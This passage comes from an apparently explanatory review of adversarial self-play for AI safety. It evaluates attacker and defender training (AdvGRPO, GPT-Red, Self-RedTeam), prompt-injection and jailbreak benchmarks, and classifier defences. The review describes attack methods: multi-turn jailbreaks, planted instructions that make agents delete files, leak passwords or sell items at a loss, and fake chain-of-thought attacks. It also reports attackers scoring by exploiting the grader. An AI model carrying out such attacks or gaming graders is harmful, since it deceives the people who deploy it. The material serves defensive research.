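| Full system | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Of the four trained defenders, the one from the full system gave harmful replies most often, but it stayed useful. Letting the attacker learn raised harmful replies from 12.7% to 19.8% but also raised compliance on XSTest from 81.2% to 94.5%. In AdvGame, a learning attacker instead lowered harmful replies and left usefulness about the same. The effect of a learning attacker seems to depend on the rest of the system.

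Hidden reasoning has also had mixed results. It reduced over-refusal in Self-RedTeam's Llama defender, but compliance on XSTest fell to 70.0% when Wen and colleagues required it of their Qwen defender.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that also trains the attacker before the contest begins. The two sides then swap every ten steps. The attacker earns one reward for the harm it draws out and another for writing a clear message that stays on topic. If the first reward ranged from 0 to 1 within a group of attacks and the second only from 0.8 to 0.9, the second would have almost no effect if the two were simply added. AdvGRPO therefore rescales both rewards to the same spread before combining them using chosen weights.

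The paper reports three runs of each version in its ablation, with different random seeds. The full system gave harmful replies to 21.8% of the WildJailbreak requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Swapping at every step instead of every ten gave 22.9%, so the interval hardly matters. The average was 30.4% without the separate rescaling and 32.1% without the attacker's early training, but the standard deviations were about 15 and 17 points. With only three runs of each, these differences could easily be chance. Most other results in this field come from single runs and could be just as unreliable.

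All of these runs were stable and kept the defender helpful. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in AdvGame, so the instability probably comes from the details of a system rather than from GRPO itself.

A stronger attacker again made the chatbot safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. When AdvGRPO replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, and compliance with the harmless requests fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

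### Conversations of several turns

Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, but a real attacker can build up to a request gradually. AdvGRPO trains attackers for this by showing them each reply before they write the next message. The judge scores every turn separately, so the attacker can learn which message made progress. It rates the reply from 0 to 10 for how far it serves the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is

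a × (c + d) / 200.

A reply with a = 8, c = 7 and d = 5 earns the attacker 0.48, while a refusal with a = 0 earns nothing. A weakness of the formula is that an on-topic, detailed reply can earn 0.5 even if it contains no harm.

Against GPT-4.1, the trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 79.1% of AdvBench's harmful requests with a single message and 90.0% with up to five turns. Before training, the same model succeeded on 23.3% and 59.1%. Training mattered more than removing a model's safeguards. A Llama model with its safeguards removed ("abliterated") succeeded on 14.1% with one message and 10.8% with several.

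Seeing the chatbot's replies may help an attacker with unfamiliar requests. SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance, did slightly better than AdvGRPO on AdvBench, which supplied training requests for both. AdvGRPO did better on HarmBench, at 91.0% compared with SEMA's 84.5%.

These numbers are all for attackers. AdvGRPO's defenders trained only against single messages, and the paper doesn't test them in longer conversations. Wen and colleagues tested theirs with X-Teaming, a separate tool that plans attacks over several turns. Their method and Self-RedTeam had both done well against single messages, but both left the chatbot vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. At least one of ten attack strategies succeeded for 94.9% of harmful requests on the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 89.9% on Self-RedTeam's version and 85.4% on Wen and colleagues' version. The success rates per attempt were 50.7%, 50.4%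 and 43.0%, respectively.

### Filtering what enters training

A developer can also control which exchanges the models learn from. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice matters more for stability than the reward does. Their evidence comes from programming, where one model both wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

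The untrained model predicted 14% of outputs correctly. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards. One of the rewards scored each answer by how many of the model's 16 attempts agreed with it, whether or not it was correct. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, including the two that rewarded correct answers. Programs with unpredictable output had filled the training data, so even rewards for correct answers carried little information. When rewarded for agreement, the model learned to repeat the same wrong answer.

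Small leaks in the filter did damage that was easy to miss. Accuracy on new programs was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. A warning sign appeared at a leak of only 5%, where the gap between how often the model agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44 during training.

The reward does matter in some settings. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output. Without the filter, runs that rewarded correct answers stayed near the starting accuracy of 53%, while runs that rewarded agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Their claim about filtering therefore holds best when many tasks are ambiguous.

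Safety training has plenty of ambiguous tasks. AdvGame already filters them, because its defender never answers a rewrite that has lost the seed's purpose. Self-RedTeam only penalizes the attacker for such a rewrite, and the defender still learns from it. Developers can't check whether a request is harmful by running it twice, so a filter on attacks has to rely on a model's judgment and will miss some ambiguous tasks. If safety training behaves like the programming tasks, which is untested, developers should compare the training judge's verdicts with an outside judge's throughout the run, because a final benchmark may reveal the problem too late.

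### Which comparisons are fair

Five studies have tested Qwen2.5-7B on the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. The table gives the share that drew harmful replies.

| Study | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.4% | (Self-RedTeam) |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
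| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 85.9% | 41.1% (copied) | 31.7% |

The untrained model's score varies by 20 points even though the model and the kind of request stay the same. The variation must come from the judges and test settings, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between two rows is weak evidence about which defender is safer.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* copied the scores for competing methods from the AdvGame paper, which undermines its apparent lead on XSTest. Its defender answered 95.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. But the untrained model also answered 95.6% in the test run for *Learning to Attack and Defend*, and only 82.4% in AdvGame's. Training barely changed compliance in either paper, so nearly all of the gap comes from differences between the two tests.

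Ablations within one paper are the fairest comparisons, since the model, data and judge stay the same. AdvGame's win over Self-RedTeam on Qwen is also fairly solid, because Paulus and colleagues tested the defender that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, and the test judge was GPT-4o, which neither method had used in training. However, AdvGame's training judge had 32 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam's, WildGuard, had 7 billion. The Llama comparison is weaker because Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam, which answered 73% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, whereas Liu and colleagues' version answered 91%.

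Wen and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3Guard, to train their defender and to produce their main results, which favours their method over one trained with a different judge. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, their defender still beat Self-RedTeam's against all five automated attack methods, but by a smaller margin. TAP, which searches through many versions of an attack, succeeded 35.6% of the time against their defender and 40.0% against Self-RedTeam's. Their Llama results for Self-RedTeam are taken from the original paper, so the gaps on Llama reflect differences in testing as well as training.

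Neither *Be Your Own Red Teamer* nor Tan and colleagues report a comparison with Self-RedTeam, and there is no sound way to rank their defenders against the others.

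## What did self-play do for a production model?

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a self-play system for safety, in July 2026 and used it to train GPT-5.6, a family of three commercial models called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to Wallace and colleagues, training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest publicly described safety training run.

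GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained by self-play against a collection of earlier models, which did not include GPT-5.6. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections, and GPT-5.6 trained on them alongside ordinary tasks. How much self-play helped GPT-5.6 therefore depends on whether it made GPT-Red a better attacker than a method using less compute would have, and on whether training against GPT-Red protects a chatbot from other attackers.

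### What the attacker may change

In one kind of task, a user asks the defender to make slides, and the defender reads market reports already on the computer. GPT-Red may alter or add a few of those reports. It may not change the user's request, the tools, or any file that gives the defender its standing instructions. In a web search task, GPT-Red may replace one result. Some tasks add further limits, such as a maximum length.

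GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it is about to change. This gives it an advantage over a real attacker. Someone who plants an instruction on a public web page doesn't normally know what the next visitor will ask an agent to do there.

GPT-Red can also practise an attack on the defender. It saves a draft in a file and submits it through a tool that puts the draft in its assigned place and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, feedback from model judges, and sometimes the probability of each word the defender wrote. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many versions at once. Anyone with an account can practise on a commercial chatbot in a similar way, but they would rarely get the word probabilities or the judges' feedback.

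To measure how much rehearsal helps, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker with no special training a fixed number of queries per test case. The attacker either made independent attempts or saw the results of its earlier attempts before writing the next one. With the same number of queries, the attacker that saw earlier results succeeded at least once in a larger share of test cases, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased. The attacker's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from rehearsal.

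### The seven steps

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where GPT-Red may insert text, and a goal, such as deleting a folder or sending a simulated password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red rehearses against that defender and submits one final attack. The rehearsals don't count towards the score.
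4. Programs and model judges check that the attack kept to the rules. If it didn't, GPT-Red's reward is 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores each side separately. It checks whether GPT-Red reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The separate scores in step 6 matter when the defender notices the attack and gives up on the slides. GPT-Red has failed because no password leaked, but the user has no slides. If the two scores had to be opposites, one side would gain from this outcome. With separate scores, neither side gains, so the defender has a reason to ignore the planted instruction and finish the slides. Simpler tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, often use opposite scores because the defender has no other task to finish.

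### Turning ordinary tasks into tests

Self-RedTeam drew its seeds from one public dataset of requests. OpenAI had a much larger supply, because it already trains its models on tasks such as searching the web, reading email and calendars, calling a developer's functions and editing code. The training program turns one of these tasks into a test by letting the defender work until it is about to read a piece of text from outside, then pausing it and giving GPT-Red that one piece of text to edit.

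Besides providing quantity, this makes the tests resemble the work that the finished model will do. Each task also comes with an existing way to grade it, so checking that the defender still completed the task takes almost no extra effort.

In some converted tasks, GPT-Red uses an image generator to alter a screenshot, a scanned page or an advertisement in a web page. If it replaces a picture that the user needs, the new one must keep the relevant facts, or the defender would fail the task for reasons unrelated to the attack. OpenAI also built jailbreak tasks, in which the attacker steers a harmless conversation towards forbidden help over one or several messages.

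For direct injections, a program automatically checks whether the defender kept every rule, and some attackers learned to look for ambiguities in the rules or the program. Wallace and colleagues call exploiting these edge cases a common trick. A defender can lose such a round without doing anything a developer would object to, so part of the measured attack success comes from attacks on the grader.

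### Did self-play beat a fixed attacker?

OpenAI compared training methods in smaller experiments, which used direct injections and a small GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had trained to help without refusing requests.

One defender trained against a fixed attacker, a second against a fixed attacker that could rehearse, and a third against an attacker that learned through self-play. The third became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. During the self-play run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell. Wallace and colleagues interpret this as the attacker finding a strategy, the defender learning to resist it, and the attacker moving on to another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later.

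This result supports training against a learning attacker more clearly than the ablations of AdvGame and MAGIC did, but the test may favour self-play. The score appears to be an average over OpenAI's six benchmarks of direct injections. Four of these contain only attacks from trained attackers, a fifth includes some, and only the sixth comes from people. A defender that practised against a trained attacker would probably do well on attacks from other trained attackers, even if it had become no harder for a person to fool.

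A second comparison matched attackers and defenders from different points in the run. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every defender, including the early ones. This is good evidence against a failure of self-play in which the two sides cycle and the attacker forgets how to beat opponents it no longer meets. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle into a few kinds of attack, as Jaques's argument predicts. They give no figures for this result.

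### One defender against many

OpenAI's attackers became more varied when they faced several defenders instead of one, and a small invented example suggests why. Suppose two attacks have these success rates:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Attack B | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Whichever works better | 60% | 50% | 55% |

An attacker that only meets Defender 1 will come to favour A. If it meets both defenders but can't tell them apart, it will come to favour B, so adding a defender changes the preferred attack but doesn't preserve variety. An attacker that can rehearse can find out which defender it is facing, use A on one and B on the other, and succeed 55% of the time. Rehearsal may therefore matter as much as the number of defenders. The defenders also need different weaknesses, because a third attack that worked 60% of the time on both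 would replace A and B. For this reason, OpenAI included models that were highly robust to different types of attack.

To test whether the attacker adapts, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had tailored them.

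An attack that beats a weak defender may fail against a strong one simply because the strong one resists more attacks of all kinds. Tailoring to a particular defender is the better explanation when attacks fail to transfer in both directions between two defenders. Because all nine defenders were frozen, the experiment examines the effect of having many opponents but doesn't test whether it helps for them to learn.

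The researchers read the final GPT-Red's attacks and judged them diverse, even within a single task. But they didn't publish a measure of that diversity, such as the effective number of tactics that can be calculated for Self-RedTeam from Liu and colleagues' data.

### Is GPT-Red better than human testers?

In the most quoted result, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Both numbers come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, which describes a test on the company's own copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The technical paper also found GPT-Red more successful than the human testers. The defender was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI removed each human-written attack from its scenario and had GPT-Red write a replacement.

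The figures are genuine, but self-play doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI gave the same job to GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without access to the defender. It did much better when it could rehearse, and GPT-Red did better still. The fair way to measure what training added is to compare GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both can rehearse. In that comparison, GPT-Red did better with the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more queries.

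Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. The comparison couldn't have shown this advantage because it fixed the scenarios in advance.

GPT-5.1 was also an easy target by then. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes an older test of prompt injections in search results and function calls. GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%.

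Two further tests were closer to real use. In one, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios it had not trained on. It could work through them in any order and apply what it learned from one to the others. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

The other target was a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it; an outside attacker would probably have neither. It then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that attacks can carry over from a simulation to a working product, but one case isn't enough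 to estimate a success rate.

### How robust did GPT-5.6 become?

The results for GPT-5.6 vary from about 50% to almost 100%, mainly because the tests left different things out of its training.

| Test | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong GPT-Red attacks | The more successful half of a set of attacks (it trained on the other half) | Within the range of just over 50% to 89% resisted |
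| New datasets | One dataset from each familiar domain, such as web search | Within the same range |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | Within the same range |
| Repeat of the injection competition, with GPT-Red attacking | The competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored attacks from the competition | Attacks written by people | All resisted, after correction of a grading mistake |
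| "Fake chain of thought" attacks | The particular attacks, though not the general type | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first three rows are the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. For the first, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. The model's resistance to these unseen attacks rose throughout training, so it learned something general. But more than one in ten of them still worked at the top of the range, and nearly half did at the bottom. These attacks are much harder to resist than those a chatbot would normally meet, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user is at risk.

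The last row shows the largest gain but is the least convincing as a held-out test. "Fake chain of thought" attacks imitate the defender's own reasoning. One of OpenAI's trained attackers discovered this category at about the same time as outside researchers. The benchmark comes from an attacker that specialised in it, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks written by models are closer to what their training produces. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore shows that OpenAI could find a serious weakness and largely repair it, but not that GPT-5.6 would resist the next category of attack to be discovered.

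The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% against GPT-5.1 counts scenarios, so the difference between them is not meaningful. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's August figures for indirect injection were 3.77% of attempts for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol, the flagship, was slightly easier to attack than the other two. This may be because less capable models sometimes fail to carry out planted instructions they have accepted, but the differences are small.

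GPT-Red succeeded in only 0.05% of its direct injection attempts against Sol. That result is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6 and could adapt only by rehearsing. A tougher test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, as *Adversarial Policies* did to expose weaknesses in simulated robots. The paper doesn't report such a test.

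### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red?

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. To isolate GPT-Red's effect, OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.6 twice, with and without its attacks. The paper reports no such comparison, which would be extremely expensive for a model of this size. The small experiments with fixed and learning attackers are the closest substitute.

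OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. This discrepancy affects the explanation for one of the largest improvements in OpenAI's older tests. Resistance to injections in connected services, such as email, rose from 65% for GPT-5.1 to 97% for GPT-5.2. An early GPT-Red may have contributed to that rise if the paper is right, but if the announcement is right, most of the failures in that test were gone before OpenAI used automated attackers of this kind in training.

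Each release from GPT-5.3 onwards was harder for GPT-Red to break than the one before. OpenAI also reports in the announcement that, on its hardest direct benchmark, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Both results fit the idea that stronger attackers lead to stronger defenders, but other parts of the training also changed over the same period.

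OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and over-refusal to check that it hadn't become robust by doing less, and reported that normal capabilities were unaffected. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives numbers for over-refusal, so readers can't compare this result with the losses that Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and Safety Self-Play caused. Those systems mainly trained against jailbreaks, where resisting an attack is nearly the same as refusing the request. A defender can resist an injection and still complete the user's task, so there may be less of a trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

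### Jailbreaks and long conversations

Most of the evidence for GPT-Red concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on jailbreaks, images, and attacks spread over several messages.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation and found it comparable to its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), which covers the versions OpenAI released for ChatGPT that month, also reports results comparable to earlier models, and calls them "directional rather than definitive" because the test was still changing. A company could therefore truthfully call a model its most robust against injections even if the model's resistance to jailbreaks had hardly changed. Anyone who takes "robust" to cover both would overestimate what GPT-Red had done by the summer of 2026.

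All of these tests left out the classifiers and other defences that surround the model in a product. The results are therefore useful for judging training, because those defences could not have affected them.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI made the attacker, the defender and most of the tests, and wrote the rules for what counts as a valid attack. This isn't a sign of bad faith, and OpenAI itself reported some of the paper's least flattering details, such as the attacks that exploit the grader. But if its researchers failed to imagine some kind of attack, that attack could be missing from GPT-Red's training, GPT-5.6's training and the benchmarks, and the scores would still look excellent.

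### Why OpenAI keeps the attacker private

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only inside the company and keeps it separate from the released models, so that the malicious abilities it was deliberately trained to have don't reach people who would misuse them. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes GPT-Red more dramatically, as a system too dangerous to let anyone else near.

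Keeping the attacker and defender as separate models is an advantage over designs with one shared model. In Self-RedTeam, the two have the same weights, so anyone who downloads the defender also gets the attacker. GPT-5.6's users get a model that was trained against GPT-Red's attacks but not rewarded for writing them.

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because they would need GPT-Red, OpenAI's collection of converted tasks, its private copy of the competition and a very large amount of computing power. They also can't check whether GPT-Red's attacks are as varied as its makers found, or how it would do against another company's chatbot. A few outside testers with supervised access could answer both questions without a public release.

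Outsiders can check parts of the work. A university group could try the comparison between fixed and learning attackers on small open models, using tasks that a program can grade. OpenAI also sells access to the defenders, so others can attack them with their own methods.

### GPT-Red in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes scaling the GPT-Red approach further and running new rounds of tests with the company's latest internal attackers. On the GPT-Red tests reused from GPT-5.6, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, and Astra's resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. At that level, the direct test can barely measure further progress. OpenAI had already retired its two older injection tests for the same reason.

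Jailbreak training seems to have caught up as well. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used GPT-Red and other attacker models to write fixed sets of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. Half of each set came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several messages. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too, and they were quite different from the ones used in training. These are better tests of generalisation than most of those for GPT-5.6.

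The same document includes an outside test that can be compared with OpenAI's own. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its injection arena on both models. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the kinds of harm, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

On OpenAI's test, failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21% of attempts, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's, the improvement was about threefold. The two tests count different things, but this doesn't explain the gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of causing a failure, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The Astra version in Gray Swan's test also had safeguards enabled, which could account for some of the improvement there if the Sol version lacked them.

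The gap is consistent with a model learning to resist the attacker it trained against better than attackers in general. Gray Swan's selection may also contain an unusual number of hard attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Astra still improved against attacks that OpenAI hadn't written, and 8.5% is a more cautious estimate of its remaining vulnerability than 0.21%.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for Astra's sibling, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If Astra, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol all took the same indirect test, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra and was only slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

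## How does the cycle help stop attacks on a live chatbot?

Self-play changes a chatbot only while its developer is training it. Once somebody attacks the finished product, the next model may be months away. Developers therefore also use simulated attacks to improve the filters around the model, which they can replace much sooner. Three processes protect a live chatbot, at very different speeds:

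| Process | Time it takes | Where simulated attacks come in |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a message or reply, or the chatbot itself refuses | Moments | Beforehand, as training examples for the classifier and the chatbot |
| The developer retrains or replaces a classifier | Hours to weeks | They expose what the classifier misses and supply new training examples |
| The developer releases a new model | Months | They become part of the model's training, as GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6 |

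### Why the speed of a fix matters

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a day with a method that works 30% of the time. If fixing the weakness takes the developer 14 days, the attackers succeed 200 × 0.3 × 14 = 840 times. If it takes one day, they succeed 60 times. If a simulated attacker finds the method before release, the real attackers may not succeed at all.

Few fixes work perfectly. If the one-day fix only lowers the success rate to 3%, six attempts a day still get through, and the total after 14 days is 60 + 13 × 6 = 138. That is far better than waiting two weeks for a perfect fix, provided the quick fix doesn't block too many honest users.

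Attackers can move quickly too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities to the Chinese developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If attackers find a new method every ten days, a developer that needs 14 days for each fix always has at least one weakness open, while one that needs a single day is exposed for one day in ten.

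Part of the delay in stopping an attack is the time before the developer hears of it. For its model Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, and it drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The developer then has to act on the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who described several ways around the company's safeguards in July. He says that one still works and that his emails go unanswered. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how long Anthropic usually takes.

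### Checking messages as they arrive

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a written "constitution" that defines harmful and allowed content. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial training examples, varies them to cover more forms of attack, and adds large amounts of harmless text so the classifiers learn what not to flag. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

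The first version had two classifiers. One screened the user's message, and the other screened the reply as the chatbot wrote it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of training, the system refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

People still got past the safeguards in a public challenge in 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded chatbot. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was close to universal. Few teams succeeded, but a single universal jailbreak can do a lot of damage on a live product once its finder shares it.

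Anthropic later replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this cut the rate at which red teamers found high-risk weaknesses from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, or from about one in 53,000 queries to one in 111,000.

A linear probe selects the exchanges that the stronger classifier needs to check. The probe is a simple formula that takes little compute and measures signs of harm in the chatbot's internal activations.

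Screening exchanges with the probe first saves a lot of compute. In a made-up example, the probe uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the strong classifier uses 100. The probe flags 10% of harmless exchanges, and the strong classifier wrongly blocks 1% of those. Harmless exchanges then use an average of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 units instead of 100, and the system blocks only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% of them. However, the system stops an attack only if both checks catch it. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the strong classifier catches 95% of those, the system stops about 90%. A developer can reduce this loss by making the probe oversensitive, since the strong classifier corrects most of its false alarms.

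Anthropic reports that its real system needs 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier did on its own, and refuses 0.05% of production traffic, which is still 500 refusals per million requests. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. That is a high bar for a successful attack, because one that got seven detailed answers would not count.

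Other checks run slightly later to look for what the live filter missed. After each reply, Claude writes a self-assessment, which comes too late to stop that reply but gives human reviewers the kind of harm that may be involved, how urgently they should look, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. Zhang and colleagues found that the self-assessment flags 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as high priority. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers, so a check on live conversations also supplies material for the next round of retraining.

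A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for those chats for 11 months. Better simulated attacks on the classifier would not have revealed this gap, because the classifier wasn't running on those chats.

### DuoGuard: a filter trained against a generator

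The self-play systems described so far mostly train a chatbot. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, apply the same idea to a filter called DuoGuard. There is no chatbot in the loop. A generator with 8 billion parameters, built on an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, writes messages that a much smaller classifier must label as harmful or harmless. Each round has five steps:

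1. The program draws a labelled text from a collection of about two million public examples in English, French, Spanish and German.
2. The generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language. Its instructions are to keep harmful texts harmful and harmless texts harmless.
3. The classifier labels each version.
4. The program adds the versions that the classifier got wrong to the training data and retrains the classifier from scratch.
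5. The generator trains with DPO, the preference method that AdvGame also uses, so that it becomes more likely to write versions that fool the classifier.

In the theory behind the loop, the generator's reward for a version is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The reward is 0.11 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 20%. The generator gets this reward for harmless text that looks harmful as well as for harmful text that looks harmless, so the classifier also gets practice at avoiding false alarms.

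A weakness of this design is that each version inherits its label from the original text. If the generator accidentally turns a harmful text into a harmless one, a correct verdict counts as a mistake, and the text enters the training data with the wrong label. As with a judge's false alarms, these errors make up a larger share of the new training examples as the classifier improves. If 2% of versions have the wrong label, they make up about 8% of the new examples when the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but half when it is wrong 2% of the time. Deng and colleagues mention data filtering among their practical additions to the method, which could remove some of the mislabeled texts.

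The loop improved the balance of languages in the data. English made up 81% of the original examples but only 13% of those added in the first round, with German at 35%, French at 27% and Spanish at 24%. The program adds only examples the classifier got wrong, so the new data probably concentrated on its weakest languages. Scores in the other three languages rose substantially after that round, with the largest gains in Spanish and German. Some of the improvement may come from having more text in those languages, which a generator could supply without any contest.

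Deng and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed harmful texts).

A filter that catches 80 of 100 harmful texts and raises 30 false alarms scores 160 / (160 + 30 + 20) = 0.76, or 76 on the paper's scale. Averaged over six benchmarks, the half-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard scored 74.9 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other languages. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 63.4 in English.

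More than half of that English lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, which tests toxic language. DuoGuard scored 91.7 on it and Llama Guard scored 48.5. Without RTP-LX, the lead shrinks from about 11 points to 5. Llama Guard did better on two of the six benchmarks, including XSTest, which measures over-refusal, so a developer worried mainly about that problem might prefer Llama Guard, the larger model.

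DuoGuard took 16.47 milliseconds per text and the large Llama Guard took 58.88, so DuoGuard was about 3.6 times as fast. The paper's claims range from 2.5 to 4.5 times. DuoGuard is small, and it outputs a set of scores instead of writing out a verdict. Speed matters in a filter that has to check every message before the user sees a reply.

Deng and colleagues used the same training data to train a different model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama on which Meta built its small Llama Guard 3. Their version scored 75.7 in English, compared with 45.2 for Meta's. A developer can therefore reuse simulated attacks collected for one filter to train its replacement.

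The paper also proves that an idealised version of the loop, in which each side responds as well as possible at every step, converges to a Nash equilibrium. The real classifier has limited capacity and trains on a finite set of examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier reaches this equilibrium.

### Retraining after a new attack

*Rapid Response* (2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through. The developer watches for new ones and quickly retrains the filter on the few examples it has seen. A filter trained on so few examples might learn only their exact wording, so a language model first writes many variations on each one, a step called "jailbreak proliferation". Filters retrained this way let through far fewer attacks, both of the kinds they had seen and of kinds they had not, though refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Automated attack-writing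 shortens the response to a real attacker because the model can produce more examples from the first one the attacker supplies.

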